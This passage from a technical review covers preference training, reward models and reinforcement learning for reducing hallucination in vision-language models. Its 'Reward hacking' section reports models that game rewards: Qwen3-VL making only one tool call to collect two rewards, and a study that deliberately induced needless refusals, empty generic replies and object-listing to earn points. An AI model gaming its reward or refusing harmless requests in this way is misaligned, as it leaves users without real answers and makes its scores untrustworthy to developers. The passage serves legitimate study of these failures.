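Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned the base model, Muffin, on the human-written answers in VQA v2.0. Their comparison separates the effects of the steps:

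| Training | Answers with an object error | Answers with any error |
|---|---|---|
| None (Muffin) | 33.6% | 74.7% |
| VQA v2.0 only | 34.3% | 65.1% |
| Full recipe with plain DPO | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| Full recipe with weighted DPO | 21.9% | 55.5% |

Half of the overall improvement came from training on VQA v2.0, before the model was trained on any preference pairs. All of the reduction in object errors came from the preference pairs. Giving extra weight to corrected words made a difference of only three answers out of 146, which could easily be chance.

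Yu and colleagues also tested whether models guess objects from the type of scene, by measuring how often they named the ten most common living-room objects when those objects were absent. LLaVA-1.5's rate was 25.2% across all pictures and 41.8% in living rooms, while RLHF-V's rose from 5.5% to 8.0%. Yu and colleagues take the smaller rise as a sign of robustness. But in kitchens RLHF-V's rate rose by more than half, from 3.8% to 5.9%, while LLaVA-1.5's rose by about a quarter, from 18.9% to 23.9%. RLHF-V guesses much less often than LLaVA-1.5, but its remaining guesses still seem to depend on the type of scene.

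### When the images make no difference

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, tested whether models learn from the images in preference pairs. They trained Bunny, a model with 3 billion weights, on 10,000 of Silkie's pairs with ordinary DPO, then repeated the training with all the images removed. On MMHal-Bench, the model trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

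The loss allows this because it rewards any change that makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones, including learning the shallow biases described earlier, which don't involve the image. The most likely explanation for the result is that Bunny had mostly learned which text sounds better. MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, so it could have missed a small benefit from the images, but it would have shown a large one.

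The remedy, called mDPO, adds two terms to the DPO loss. The first is an image contrast. It keeps the request and the preferred answer fixed and compares the original image v with a damaged copy v′:

−log σ(β · log[p(y⁺ | v, x) / p_ref(y⁺ | v, x)] − β · log[p(y⁺ | v′, x) / p_ref(y⁺ | v′, x)])

Because the text is the same on both sides, the model can reduce this term only by responding to the difference between the images. The damaged copy is a random crop of less than 20% of the original. For Bunny, this worked much better than an unrelated image, which is too easy to tell apart from the original. With the crops, 27.0% of its descriptions on Object HalBench named an absent object, compared with 40.7% with unrelated images.

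The derivation above doesn't justify mDPO's image contrast, although the term looks like DPO. Z depends on the image, so it no longer cancels when the two sides have different images, and mDPO leaves it out. The term is a plausible training signal, but whether it helps has to be tested in experiments.

The second term, the anchor, deals with a different weakness. DPO controls only the gap between two log-ratios, so −1 and −6 give exactly the same margin as +2 and −3. In the first case, the preferred answer has become less probable than it was before training, and the lost probability has gone to answers that nobody judged. Wang and colleagues saw the probability of preferred answers fall often during DPO. The anchor is

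−log σ(β · log[p(y⁺ | v, x) / p_ref(y⁺ | v, x)])

With β = 0.1, it adds 0.60 to the loss when the preferred answer's log-ratio is +2 and 0.74 when it is −1, so training now favours the first case.

The table shows the results for Bunny and LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion weights. The first column of figures gives the share of MMHal-Bench answers that contain a hallucination. The coverage figures come from AMBER.

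| Model | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Descriptions naming an absent object | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | 0.58 | 43.0% | 75.6% |
| with DPO | 0.56 | 44.3% | 74.1% |
| with mDPO | 0.42 | 27.0% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.57 | 54.7% | 51.8% |
| with DPO | 0.65 | 49.0% | 55.1% |
| with mDPO | 0.54 | 35.7% | 52.4% |

Plain DPO barely helped Bunny on MMHal-Bench and made LLaVA-1.5 worse. mDPO clearly helped Bunny, but it lowered LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate only from 0.57 to 0.54, a difference of about three questions. Bunny also lost 8 points of coverage, so part of its improvement came from mentioning less. LLaVA-1.5's coverage rose slightly, though less than it did with plain DPO.

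Bunny's improvement also varied across question types. About half of its gain in average MMHal-Bench score came from questions with a false premise, such as a question about an object that isn't in the picture. Its score on these rose from 0.83 to 4.17 out of 6, while its score on questions about attributes fell from 3.92 to 3.08. Leaving out the image contrast raised Bunny's hallucination rate from 0.42 to 0.53, and leaving out the anchor raised it to 0.48, so the image contrast did more to reduce hallucination.

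### What the comparison image should look like

A crop usually removes only part of what an answer describes. Suppose the preferred answer is "a wooden table next to a sink" and the crop contains only the table. The image contrast lowers the probability of the whole answer for the crop, even though the part about the table is still correct. Yang and colleagues argue that this makes models' answers shorter and less likely to describe details, and that it erodes knowledge the models use for other tasks. In their tests, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on TextVQA, which asks about printed text in photographs, fell from 58.2% before preference training to 47.3% after mDPO.

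However, the image contrast may not be the main cause of such losses. On KIE-HVQA, another test of reading text in images, mDPO lowered a model's accuracy from 43.5% to 27.8%, while plain DPO on the same training data lowered it to 29.0% (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*). Most of the drop on this test must therefore come from something the two methods share, such as the preference data or the DPO loss itself.

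Yang and colleagues' own method, HII-DPO, uses the plain DPO loss, without an image contrast, on pairs about pictures in which a typical object, such as a kitchen sink, has been covered up. This lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions that named an absent object from 52.7% to 4.0%, while accuracy on TextVQA stayed at 58.2%. When they instead used the covered-up pictures to add an image contrast to training on another set of pairs, the share fell further, to 1.5%, but scores on all four general tests were slightly lower than with that set alone.

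HII-DPO may also allow a shortcut. In many of its pairs, the rejected answer names an object that usually belongs in the scene, so a model could do well by never mentioning typical objects, such as sinks in kitchens. Low hallucination rates can't rule this out, and the main results don't include coverage, which would help reveal it.

OPPO, which Zou and colleagues published in June 2026, keeps the image contrast but adds a picture that is easier to read than the original. They noticed that models often attend to the right part of an image and still give the wrong answer. For example, one misread the bus number 727 as 720. Enlarging the region that LLaVA-1.5 was attending to raised its TextVQA accuracy from 49.3% to 58.1% without any training.

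OPPO therefore uses three versions of each picture: one that enlarges the region relevant to the question, the original, and one blurred with noise. Training pushes the log-ratio of the correct answer to be higher for the enlarged version than for the original, and higher for the original than for the noisy one. In the bus example, the model should become more confident in "727" as the digits become clearer. OPPO also includes the ordinary DPO loss, extra weight on the words where the two answers differ, and a token-by-token penalty for drifting from the reference model.

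On LLaVA-NeXT, an 8-billion-weight successor to LLaVA-1.5, OPPO lowered the share of descriptions that named an absent object from 11.3% to 4.3%. Without the terms that compare pictures, OPPO lowered it only to 9.0%. But OPPO also lowered accuracy on the KIE-HVQA test from 43.5% to 31.6%. Zou and colleagues attribute part of this drop to the test's long, complicated prompts, which a small model may follow less well after training against hallucination. For a team building a document reader, a 12-point loss would outweigh most gains in image description.

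### Easy pairs and hard pairs

Some pairs are much easier than others. If the picture shows one dog, a rejected answer about a herd of elephants teaches the model very little, while one that gets the breed wrong could teach it something new. Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) found in *DA-DPO* that DPO quickly widens the gap between the two answers in easy pairs but makes much less progress on hard ones. They call this overfitting to the easy pairs and blame it for the loss of general skills.

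Training on preference pairs can severely reduce a model's accuracy in visual reasoning. Qiu and colleagues evaluated a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained with DPO on 180,000 automatically made pairs. The share of its AMBER descriptions that contained a hallucination barely changed, from 36.4% to 35.7%, but its accuracy on GQA, a test of visual reasoning, fell from 62.0% to 45.3%.

DA-DPO uses two existing models to estimate how easy each pair is. CLIP scores how well each answer matches the image, and LLaVA-1.5 scores how probable each answer is. A large gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers suggests an easy pair. DA-DPO converts each model's gap to a number between 0 and 1, takes a weighted average of the two and adds 1. It then multiplies β by the result, so a pair with an average of 0.8 gets 1.8 times the normal β.

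With this change, hallucinations on AMBER fell to 28.0% and accuracy on GQA was 59.8%, close to where it started. Deleting the easiest pairs instead didn't work as well. Removing 10%, 25% or 50% of them left GQA accuracy between 53% and 56% and lowered scores on SEED-Bench, a general test, below plain DPO's.

Qiu and colleagues also sorted the data by CLIP's estimate of difficulty and trained a separate model on each quarter. The model trained on the easiest quarter named an absent object in 52.7% of its Object HalBench descriptions, compared with 41.3% for the model trained on the hardest quarter. Sorting by LLaVA's estimate showed no clear trend. The researchers suspect that many of the hardest pairs are mislabeled, since two answers can also be hard to tell apart when the "rejected" one is actually correct.

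Zhang and colleagues had used a very similar formula for MM-RLHF in 2025, for the opposite reason. They train on every pair of answers with different ranks, including close calls such as third against fourth place, and want the clear cases to count more. A reward model trained on the same human annotations scores both answers, and the difference δ between its scores sets β for the pair:

β(δ) = β₀ · [1 + w · (1 − exp(−k · δ))]

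The constant w sets the largest possible increase in β, and k sets how quickly β approaches that limit. With β₀ = 0.1, w = 0.5 and k = 0.5, β is 0.11 for a narrow difference of 0.5 and 0.14 for a wide difference of 4.

Both methods thus raise β for pairs with a wide gap. Zhang and colleagues say that this gives those pairs more influence, while Qiu and colleagues say that it gives them less. Each is right about a different phase of training, as the strength of the push, β · σ(−margin), shows:

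| Gap between the two log-ratios | Push with β = 0.1 | Push with β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.054 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.004 |

Doubling β doubles the push at first, but the push also fades faster, and once the gap passes about 9, it is weaker than with the smaller β. A pair with a high β therefore has a strong effect early in training and little effect later. It is unclear which phase produces the benefits, and a team that copies either formula should test different values for its constants.

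MM-RLHF also adds a supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer, which helps to keep its probability from falling, much like mDPO's anchor. This didn't suit every model, and InternVL2-1B did better without it. The table shows some of the results for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a model from 2024:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour, average of several tests (lower is better) | 40.2% | 13.9% |
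| Win rate on WildVision, a test of conversation | 15.2% | 37.2% |
| OCRBench, reading text | 62.3% | 69.3% |
| MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination (lower is better) | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Descriptions naming an absent object (lower is better) | 44.0% | 41.7% |
| MME-RealWorld in English, high-resolution images | 48.4% | 47.0% |

The gains in safety and conversation are large, and most of the other tests improved a little. These gains are the combined effect of the human-labelled data, the scaling of β and the added loss, so they don't show how much the scaling contributes. The preferred answers came mostly from much stronger models such as GPT-4o, so some of the improvement may be distillation. GPT-4o also judged the tests that needed a judge, and it may favour a model trained on its answers.

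Hallucination hardly changed, although MM-RLHF has far more pairs than RLHF-V. MM-RLHF covers many kinds of task, and relatively few of its pairs isolate a single false detail as a human correction does. What preference training improves seems to depend heavily on how the two answers in each pair differ.

### Do the gains carry over to newer models?

Much of the evidence above comes from LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model that hallucinates often. Zou and colleagues compared the methods on LLaVA-1.5 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL from 2025, each with 7 billion weights, using the same 8,000 pairs. The figures are the percentages of answers or descriptions that contain a hallucination.

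| Method | LLaVA-1.5, MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-1.5, AMBER | Qwen2.5-VL, MMHal-Bench | Qwen2.5-VL, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 59.2 | 40.4 | 27.5 | 21.1 |
| DPO | 65.8 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 20.5 |
| mDPO | 65.2 | 24.5 | 27.2 | 20.8 |
| OPPO | 52.0 | 14.9 | 25.4 | 19.2 |

On AMBER, mDPO lowered LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate by 16 points but Qwen2.5-VL's by only 0.3. OPPO did best on both models, but it improved Qwen2.5-VL by about 2 points on each test, which is two questions on MMHal-Bench. Even the results for the older model differ between papers. For LLaVA-1.5 with mDPO, Wang and colleagues reported a hallucination rate of 54% on MMHal-Bench, while Zou and colleagues reported 65.2%.

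The gains were smaller partly because Qwen2.5-VL started with far fewer errors. It may also have had preference training before its release. The choice of pairs probably matters too. Many of the 8,000 pairs came from the RLAIF-V dataset, where other, mostly older models had written the answers, so they weren't on-policy for Qwen2.5-VL. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

A second experiment on the same model family gave a more hopeful result. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, trained the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5-VL on 5,700 pairs from RLHF-V's public dataset. Plain DPO lowered the share of descriptions naming an absent object from 43.2% to 30.6%. But the hallucination rate rose from 0.49 to 0.52 on MMHal-Bench, which has more varied questions.

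Their own method, UE-DPO, automates something like what RLHF-V does with human corrections. It blurs the image to find words in the preferred answer that the model seems to predict without relying much on the picture. For this model, it gives those words up to 15% more weight. In rejected answers, it reduces the penalty on some words that do depend on the picture, because rejected answers usually contain correct details too. With UE-DPO, the two figures fell to 16.7% and 0.41.

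The model also became more cautious, and its accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions dropped from 90.0% to 85.1%. Zhang, Mao and colleagues attribute a similar result for LLaVA-1.5 to fewer "yes" answers. This caution replaces one kind of error with another when the model denies the existence of things that are plainly visible.

LLaVA-OneVision-7B showed a similar trade-off. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, DA-DPO lowered the model's hallucination rate on AMBER from 70.4% to 51.8%, but its coverage fell from 74.8% to 64.1% and its LLaVA-Bench score dropped from 80.0 to 73.7.

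Newer models can evidently still benefit from preference training, but the large reductions reported for LLaVA-1.5 are a poor guide to how much. The models in these experiments have at most 13 billion weights, and none is newer than Qwen2.5-VL, which Alibaba has since replaced twice. Wang and colleagues' control may be the most useful part of this work to copy for a current model. A team can train once on its pairs with the images and once without them. If the two models score the same, the team should fix the pairs before trying another loss.

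## Reward models and reinforcement learning

DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so the assistant gets no feedback on the new answers it starts to write during training. RLHF, the older method, provides this feedback through a reward model, which can score any answer, including one no person has read.

### Turning preferences into a score

A reward model usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned assistant. The assistant turns its last vector into a probability for every possible next token. The reward model instead turns the vector at the end of a finished answer into a single number, the reward r. Sun and colleagues built the reward model for LLaVA-RLHF this way and trained it on their 10,000 human comparisons. The loss for one pair is

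L = −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))

DPO uses the same loss, with β times the log-ratios in place of the rewards.

Suppose an untrained reward model gives 0.4 to the correct answer about the strawberry yogurt and 1.2 to the wrong one. These scores imply a probability of σ(−0.8), or 0.31, that people prefer the correct answer, and the loss is 1.17. Training raises the first score and lowers the second. Once the two scores have swapped, the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself, and scores for answers to different requests aren't comparable.

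### Raising the score without drifting

Reinforcement learning then maximises the same average as in the derivation of DPO, the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model:

r(y) − β · log[p(y | v, x) / p_ref(y | v, x)]

The table shows the effect of the penalty on two answers when β is 0.1.

| Answer | Reward | Probability relative to the reference model | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
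| "No, but there are strawberries and some yogurt" | 1.5 | 2 times | 0.07 | 1.43 |
| A long answer that praises the well-stocked refrigerator | 2.0 | 1,000 times | 0.69 | 1.31 |

The reward model scores the long answer higher, but the short one scores higher after the penalty. With β = 0.01, the long answer would still score higher after the penalty, at 1.93 against 1.49. The penalty is useful because the reward model was trained on answers similar to the reference model's, and its scores are less reliable for very different text.

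In each round, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes each answer more probable if its total is higher than expected and less probable if it is lower. Sun and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses another network, the value model, to predict the expected total. PPO therefore needs four large networks at once: the assistant, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. To fit them on one chip, the team trained small sets of added weights and froze the original ones.

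Many newer projects use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has no value model. The assistant writes several answers to the same request, and the software compares each answer's score with the group's average. If four answers score 3, 1, 1 and −1, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the first answer is 1.41 standard deviations above average. Training makes the first answer more probable and the last less probable, and the middle two have no effect. If all four answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that request.

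### LLaVA-RLHF

Sun and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on 72,000 requests: 50,000 from LLaVA conversations, 12,000 multiple-choice questions and 10,000 yes/no questions. They used only the first question from each conversation, because the GPT-4 answers before later questions might contain hallucinations.

In early runs, the reward model sometimes failed to notice hallucinations. It had started as a copy of the fine-tuned assistant, so it probably misread many of the same pictures. Sun and colleagues made three changes and called the result factually augmented RLHF:

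- **Captions.** The reward model reads five human captions along with each COCO photograph, both in training and when it scores answers. For the multiple-choice questions, it reads written explanations of the correct answer. The assistant never sees these texts.
- **Known answers.** If a question has a known answer, such as "yes" or option B, a different answer loses reward.
- **Length.** Longer answers lose reward, because models trained with RLHF tended to write more, and longer answers contained more hallucinations.

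The table shows results for an assistant with 7 billion weights. Higher scores are better on all three tests, and MMHal-Bench scores go up to 6.

| Training | Reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | None | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 |
| Plain RLHF | 7 billion weights | 87.8 | 1.8 | 50.8 |
| Plain RLHF | 13 billion weights | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 |
| Factually augmented RLHF | 13 billion weights | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 |

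With plain RLHF, the larger reward model added 5.6 points on LLaVA-Bench, but general skills fell. The three changes recovered most of the lost skill and improved the hallucination score by 0.3. Sun and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the results don't show which one helped.

Their paper also reports a 60% improvement on MMHal-Bench, which matches the rise from the original LLaVA's 1.3 to 2.1. But better fine-tuning data produced 0.5 of that 0.8-point gain before any reinforcement learning.

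In their work on RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues had people check answers from the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-RLHF. They found at least one hallucination in 72.6% of its answers, compared with 80.8% for LLaVA and 61.0% for LLaVA-1.5, which had no preference training. Yet LLaVA-RLHF had scored 95.6 on LLaVA-Bench at the same size. When asked about a photograph of a black dog watching television, it also listed two people, two remote controls, a chair and a bowl. Yu and colleagues use this answer to show how confidently it describes things that aren't there. They were promoting a rival method, but their annotators checked every model's answers in the same way.

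Sun and colleagues also used their reward model to filter LLaVA's fine-tuning data. Removing 30%, 50% or 70% of the examples gave LLaVA-Bench scores between 81.2 and 81.8, compared with 81.0 for the original LLaVA, and scores on the other tests hardly changed. One reason they suggest is that SFT, as described earlier, includes no feedback that an answer is wrong.

### Writing a critique before scoring

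A single number doesn't explain what is wrong with an answer, and training on pairs alone wastes the reasons that annotators write down. Zhang and colleagues used those reasons in the reward model for MM-RLHF. It has two outputs: one writes a critique of the answer, and the other reads the image, request, answer and critique and gives a score. For critiques c⁺ and c⁻ of the two answers, the scoring loss is

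−log σ(r(y⁺, c⁺) − r(y⁻, c⁻))

Training adds this to an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the text of the critiques. The scoring part learns from the annotators' critiques, so early mistakes in the model's own critiques don't affect its training. In use, it relies only on the model's critiques.

The annotators' notes were accurate but short, so GPT-4o expanded them under instructions not to add new claims. Zhang and colleagues tested the versions on the same 170 pairs as GPT-4o:

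| Version | Pairs ranked correctly | Requests with every pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 75% | 50% |
| Critiques learned from the short notes | 79% | 57% |
| Critiques learned from the expanded notes | 85% | 67% |
| Same model, given human critiques | 93% | 87% |

The last row suggests that most of the remaining errors come from bad critiques, not from turning a critique into a score. The benefit of the short notes is less certain, because the 170 pairs come from only about 46 requests and the paper's results for separate categories imply 57%, not 50%, for the version without critiques. Sampling several critiques and averaging the scores made the results worse, because an occasional bad critique skewed the average.

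Writing critiques also slows reinforcement learning, which needs scores for several answers to every request. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) uses a reward model, built on a 4-billion-weight Molmo2, that scores all the answers to a request in one pass without writing a critique. This model has the highest average among open models on six reward benchmarks. Training an assistant on its scores with GRPO improved open-ended answers and preserved results on multiple-choice and short-answer tests.

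### What reward-model benchmarks measure

A benchmark for reward models contains pairs of answers, with the better answer in each pair labeled. The usual score is the share of pairs in which the reward model ranks the better answer higher. VL-RewardBench has 1,247 pairs: 749 about hallucination, 317 about reasoning and 181 about general requests. Multimodal RewardBench has 5,211 pairs in areas that include correctness, knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety.

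Reward models' benchmark scores have risen quickly. *MSRL* (2026) reports a VL-RewardBench score of 51.0% for the MM-RLHF reward model and 71.4% for R1-Reward, a later model of the same size. But training with a higher-scoring reward model doesn't guarantee a better assistant.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan et al., October 2026) showed that benchmark scores can be misleading. It built reward models without human preference labels. Each training pair is a caption from PixMo and an altered copy, in which, for example, "a red fence" becomes "a blue fence". The reward model is a frozen Qwen3-VL with a small trained layer, which has 2,048 weights for the 2-billion-weight model.

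They trained two such reward models on different parts of the data. One part contained the alterations that lowered CLIP's score for how well the caption matched the image the most, and the other contained those that lowered it the least. This is how the two compared:

| Test | Alterations CLIP hardly noticed | Alterations CLIP noticed most |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | 59.7% | 60.3% |
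| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 63.4% | 56.8% |

The two models are practically tied on the first benchmark but differ by 6.4 points in judging hallucination. A gap that large across 749 pairs is unlikely to be due to chance. The reversal on reasoning is less certain because it rests on 317 pairs. A team that compared the models only on the first benchmark would miss that one is clearly better at catching hallucinations.

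Answer length can also distort a benchmark. On the safety and bias part of Multimodal RewardBench, Li and colleagues' smallest reward model scored 99.8% and a larger one scored 18.7%. The smallest tended to give higher scores to shorter answers and the larger one to longer answers, so this part mostly measured each model's length bias.

The researchers then had reward models choose the best of 16 answers from an assistant, which is closer to how a team would use them. Benchmark rank did not predict which reward model chose best. They also trained a reward model on the assistant's successes and failures, as labelled by automatic checks. Its choices lowered the share of captions naming an absent object by 5.1 points, although it scored only 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, below both comparison models. The researchers used the same object check to label the captions and to measure the result, so the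 gain may not extend to errors in colour or position.

*R-Align* (2026) found that, for text-only models, the accuracy of a reward model's labels on one benchmark had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of assistants trained with that reward model. The correlation was 0.95 for a score that also required the reward model to give sound reasons. A reward model can pick the right answer for a bad reason. If it favours an answer for its length, for example, reinforcement learning then pushes the assistant towards longer answers.

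### How Qwen3-VL combines rules and judges

Recent systems often use reinforcement learning without a reward model trained specifically on human preferences. Qwen3-VL's developers split reinforcement learning into two phases. The first uses about 30,000 requests on mathematics, coding, logic, visual puzzles and locating objects, whose answers a rule or a program can check.

They chose these requests by difficulty. An early version of their largest model answered each image request 16 times, and they discarded requests it never got right. For each model they trained, they also removed requests it already answered correctly more than 90% of the time (at least 15 of 16 attempts). This is probably because, as with GRPO, there is little to learn from a request when nearly every attempt gets the same score. They also ran small trials to find data sources with little potential for improvement, and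 penalised answers in a different language from the request.

The second phase covers general use, including captions, document reading, image questions and clock reading. It rewards answers for following the user's instructions and for matching people's preferences. Rules determine the reward when an answer has a clear standard, such as valid JSON, a structured text format that software can read. For the rest, Qwen2.5-VL-72B or the text model Qwen3 compares the answer with a reference answer. Like the captions Sun and colleagues gave their reward model, the reference answer means the judge doesn't have to rely only on its own reading of the picture.

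The developers also use this phase to correct habits from fine-tuning. A model that has seen thousands of four-legged dogs may answer "four" when asked to count the legs of a dog drawn with five. The developers include difficult clock-reading tasks and counting tasks with unexpected answers, where assumptions lead to the wrong answer and a rule can check the result. Other faults, such as repetition and mixing languages, are too rare in ordinary requests for training to correct them efficiently, so the developers collect requests known to trigger these faults and penalise them in the model's responses.

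### What a program can check

Rule-based rewards work for only some instruction following. Zeng and colleagues used VISA's checks for reinforcement learning, setting the reward to the share of a request's constraints that the answer met.

Suppose a user asks for a formal description of a kitchen in exactly three sentences that includes the word "sink" and correctly states what is to the left of the stove. Code can count the sentences and find the word, but a model has to judge the tone and check the position against the image. An answer that gets only the position wrong meets three of the four requirements and scores 0.75.

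| Code can check | A model has to judge |
|---|---|
| Number of words, sentences or paragraphs | Tone, role and suitability for an audience |
| Required or forbidden words, and how often they appear | Whether a summary or an argument makes sense |
| JSON, lists, headings and number of decimal places | Colours, positions and other details of the image |

Code can check an object count, such as "seven boats", only when the correct number is already known. Otherwise, a model has to look at the picture. Of the 310 constraint types in VISA's final list, 181 concern attributes or spatial relations, so training only on what code can check would leave out much of what makes an instruction multimodal.

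Reinforcement learning gave almost the same score on constraints as fine-tuning on VISA's examples (66.9 against 67.2) but did better on perception, as described earlier. It raised the student's average on seven general tests from 70.5 to 72.9, while fine-tuning raised it to 71.0. More than half of the gain from reinforcement learning came from one test, MathVista, where the score rose from 78.8 to 87.9.

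### Reward hacking

Reinforcement learning favors any behavior that raises the score, including behavior the developers didn't intend. LLaVA-RLHF's longer answers are an early example, and it used the captions and length penalty to correct them.

Qwen3-VL's developers met another case when they trained models to call software tools while working on an image, for instance to enlarge a detail. They gave one reward for a correct final answer and another for sound reasoning over several steps. Early models increasingly made just one tool call, however difficult the task, apparently because one was enough to earn both rewards. The developers added a third reward that compares the number of calls with a target, which Qwen2.5-VL-72B had estimated in advance from the task's difficulty. This removes the advantage of always making one call, but a model could still make useless calls to reach the target.

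In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) set up such failures on purpose. They used GRPO with three rewards to train four sizes of Qwen3-VL to answer harmless requests about images and refuse risky ones.

The first reward depends only on whether the response contains a refusal phrase. A refusal scores +3 on a risky request and −1.5 on a harmless one, while an answer scores −3 and +1.5. If a model can't distinguish risky requests from harmless ones, refusing has the higher expected reward when the chance of risk is above one in three.

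The first reward also doesn't measure the quality of an answer. It subtracts 0.01 points per word and adds 0.1 if the answer is longer than five words. A correct answer of 60 words to a harmless request therefore scores 1.5 + 0.1 − 0.6 = 1.0, while an empty remark of seven words scores 1.53. The length penalty that helped LLaVA-RLHF makes things worse here because nothing else rewards the content.

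The second reward gives refusals fewer points and adds up to 3 points for using the same words as a reference answer. If the full answer contains 36% of the reference's words and the empty remark contains 4%, the full answer now scores higher, at 1.80 against 1.13.

The third reward also adds points for naming things on a list of the image's contents and subtracts points for content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference. It checks only which words appear, so a model can earn points by listing objects without using them in its answer.

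A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then read the answers to 320 test requests and decided which were cases of reward hacking, such as needless refusals or generic replies. The table gives the percentage it counted as hacking:

| Model size | Refusal only | With reference answer | With image word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4 billion | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8 billion | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
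| 32 billion | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

Adding a reference answer helped at every size. Larger models hacked the reward less, but size didn't make up for a bad reward. With the first reward, the judge rated 54.9% of the 32-billion-weight model's answers worse than its answers before reinforcement learning. With the second, 26.4% still got worse, even though the average score improved slightly.

Some of the bad answers may have been just as bad before training, so Yao and colleagues looked only at answers whose reward had risen since fine-tuning. In several settings, hacking was more common among these than among all answers, which suggests that the training itself was a cause. Hacking was also more common when they added requests whose risk was unclear, rising from 42.6% to 48.1% for the smallest model with the first reward.

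The image word list raised hacking by 2.2 to 3.4 points, or about 7 to 11 answers out of 320. Each difference alone could be chance, but all four were increases. Yao and colleagues propose fixing this by having a VLM judge whether the image supports the answer. On chart questions, adding such a judge lowered hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%.

They conclude that the reliability of the check determines whether visual evidence helps. This is plausible, but the comparison changes both the task and the check. The same judge model gave rewards on the chart questions and later counted the instances of hacking, so the assistant may partly have learned to satisfy that judge. All the models come from one family, and people did not check the results on a large scale.

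In a more extreme test, an exact refusal sentence earned 5 points and almost everything else lost points. GRPO led to hacking in 48–53% of answers, compared with 67–68% for RLOO, another method that compares answers to the same request. With a third method, DAPO, the rate fell from 67.2% for the smallest model to 45.5% for the one with 8 billion weights. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable. Part of GRPO's advantage may be that it learns more slowly, which would also delay learning from a good reward.

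### When to choose this route over DPO

DPO is the easier place to start because it takes less compute than reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues chose it for RLHF-V because RLHF has to train several large models and sample many answers during training. If a team mainly wants better descriptions of everyday photographs and has a few thousand good preference pairs, reinforcement learning may not be worth the extra work.

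Reinforcement learning makes more sense when good answers are hard to write but easy to check, as with mathematics, counting and strict formats. The assistant also has to succeed some of the time, because otherwise there is no good answer to reinforce. For open-ended requests, the team needs a judge that has access to captions, reference answers or other independent information about the image.

There is little direct evidence on whether reinforcement learning or training on preference pairs gives better results. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B scored 64.9 on MM-IFEval after reinforcement learning with VISA's checks and 61.7 after training on MM-IFDPO, a set of 23,000 preference pairs. But the two runs used different data, which may explain the difference.

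A team can test its reward with little work before choosing a training method. It can sample 16 answers to each of a few hundred requests, take the answer to each that the reward scores highest, and have people compare those picks with random ones. A random baseline is also useful for DPO. When Li and colleagues trained an assistant on pairs of its own answers, the share of its captions naming an absent object fell from 44.6% to 39.0% with pairs chosen by a reward model, but also fell to 41.2% with random pairs. If people can't tell the reward's picks from random ones, the team should fix the reward before training on it with either method.

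## What a student model inherits from its teacher

Teacher models supply target answers, preference labels and rewards, and their mistakes can reach a student through any of the three. Target answers pass on mistakes most directly, because supervised fine-tuning makes the student more likely to produce every word in them, including the wrong ones.

### How a false detail becomes a habit

Suppose a teacher mentions a clock above the stove when describing a photograph of a kitchen, but the photograph shows no clock. The student can then lower its loss on the word "clock" only by learning to connect it with things that are in the image, such as the stove and the cupboards, or with the words that come before it. After enough examples like this, the student also mentions clocks when it describes other kitchens that don't have one.

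A true detail can have the same effect if the student can't see it. Sun and colleagues point out that whoever writes the target answers doesn't know what the student can make out, so the training teaches it to guess. Suppose the training photographs do contain clocks, but the clocks are too small for the student's vision encoder, and every target answer states the hour. If all twelve hours are equally common, the student minimizes its loss on the hour, at 2.48, by giving each hour a probability of 1/12. If it gave half its probability to "I can't read the clock" and split the rest evenly among the hours, the loss would be 3.18. Training therefore teaches the student to name an hour at random rather than say that it can't read the clock.

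Developers often crop training images at random to add variety, which can also create the mismatch by cutting out an object that the answer mentions. When Yu and colleagues added cropping to RLHF-V's training, accuracy on VQA v2.0 fell from 80.0% to 77.1%. The share of answers with any hallucination rose from 55.5% to 59.6%, but object errors became slightly rarer. These hallucination differences amount to only five or six answers out of 146.

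### How many examples are wrong

Shiono and colleagues audited 100 examples written with GPT-4 and GPT-4V and found that 95 matched their image and 83 followed the instruction about format. One of the mismatches was a question with the false premise that two horses were pulling a carriage. With a sample this small, the true share of mismatches could be from about 2% to 11%. At 5%, a set as large as LLaVA's 158,000 examples would contain about 7,900 that don't match their image.

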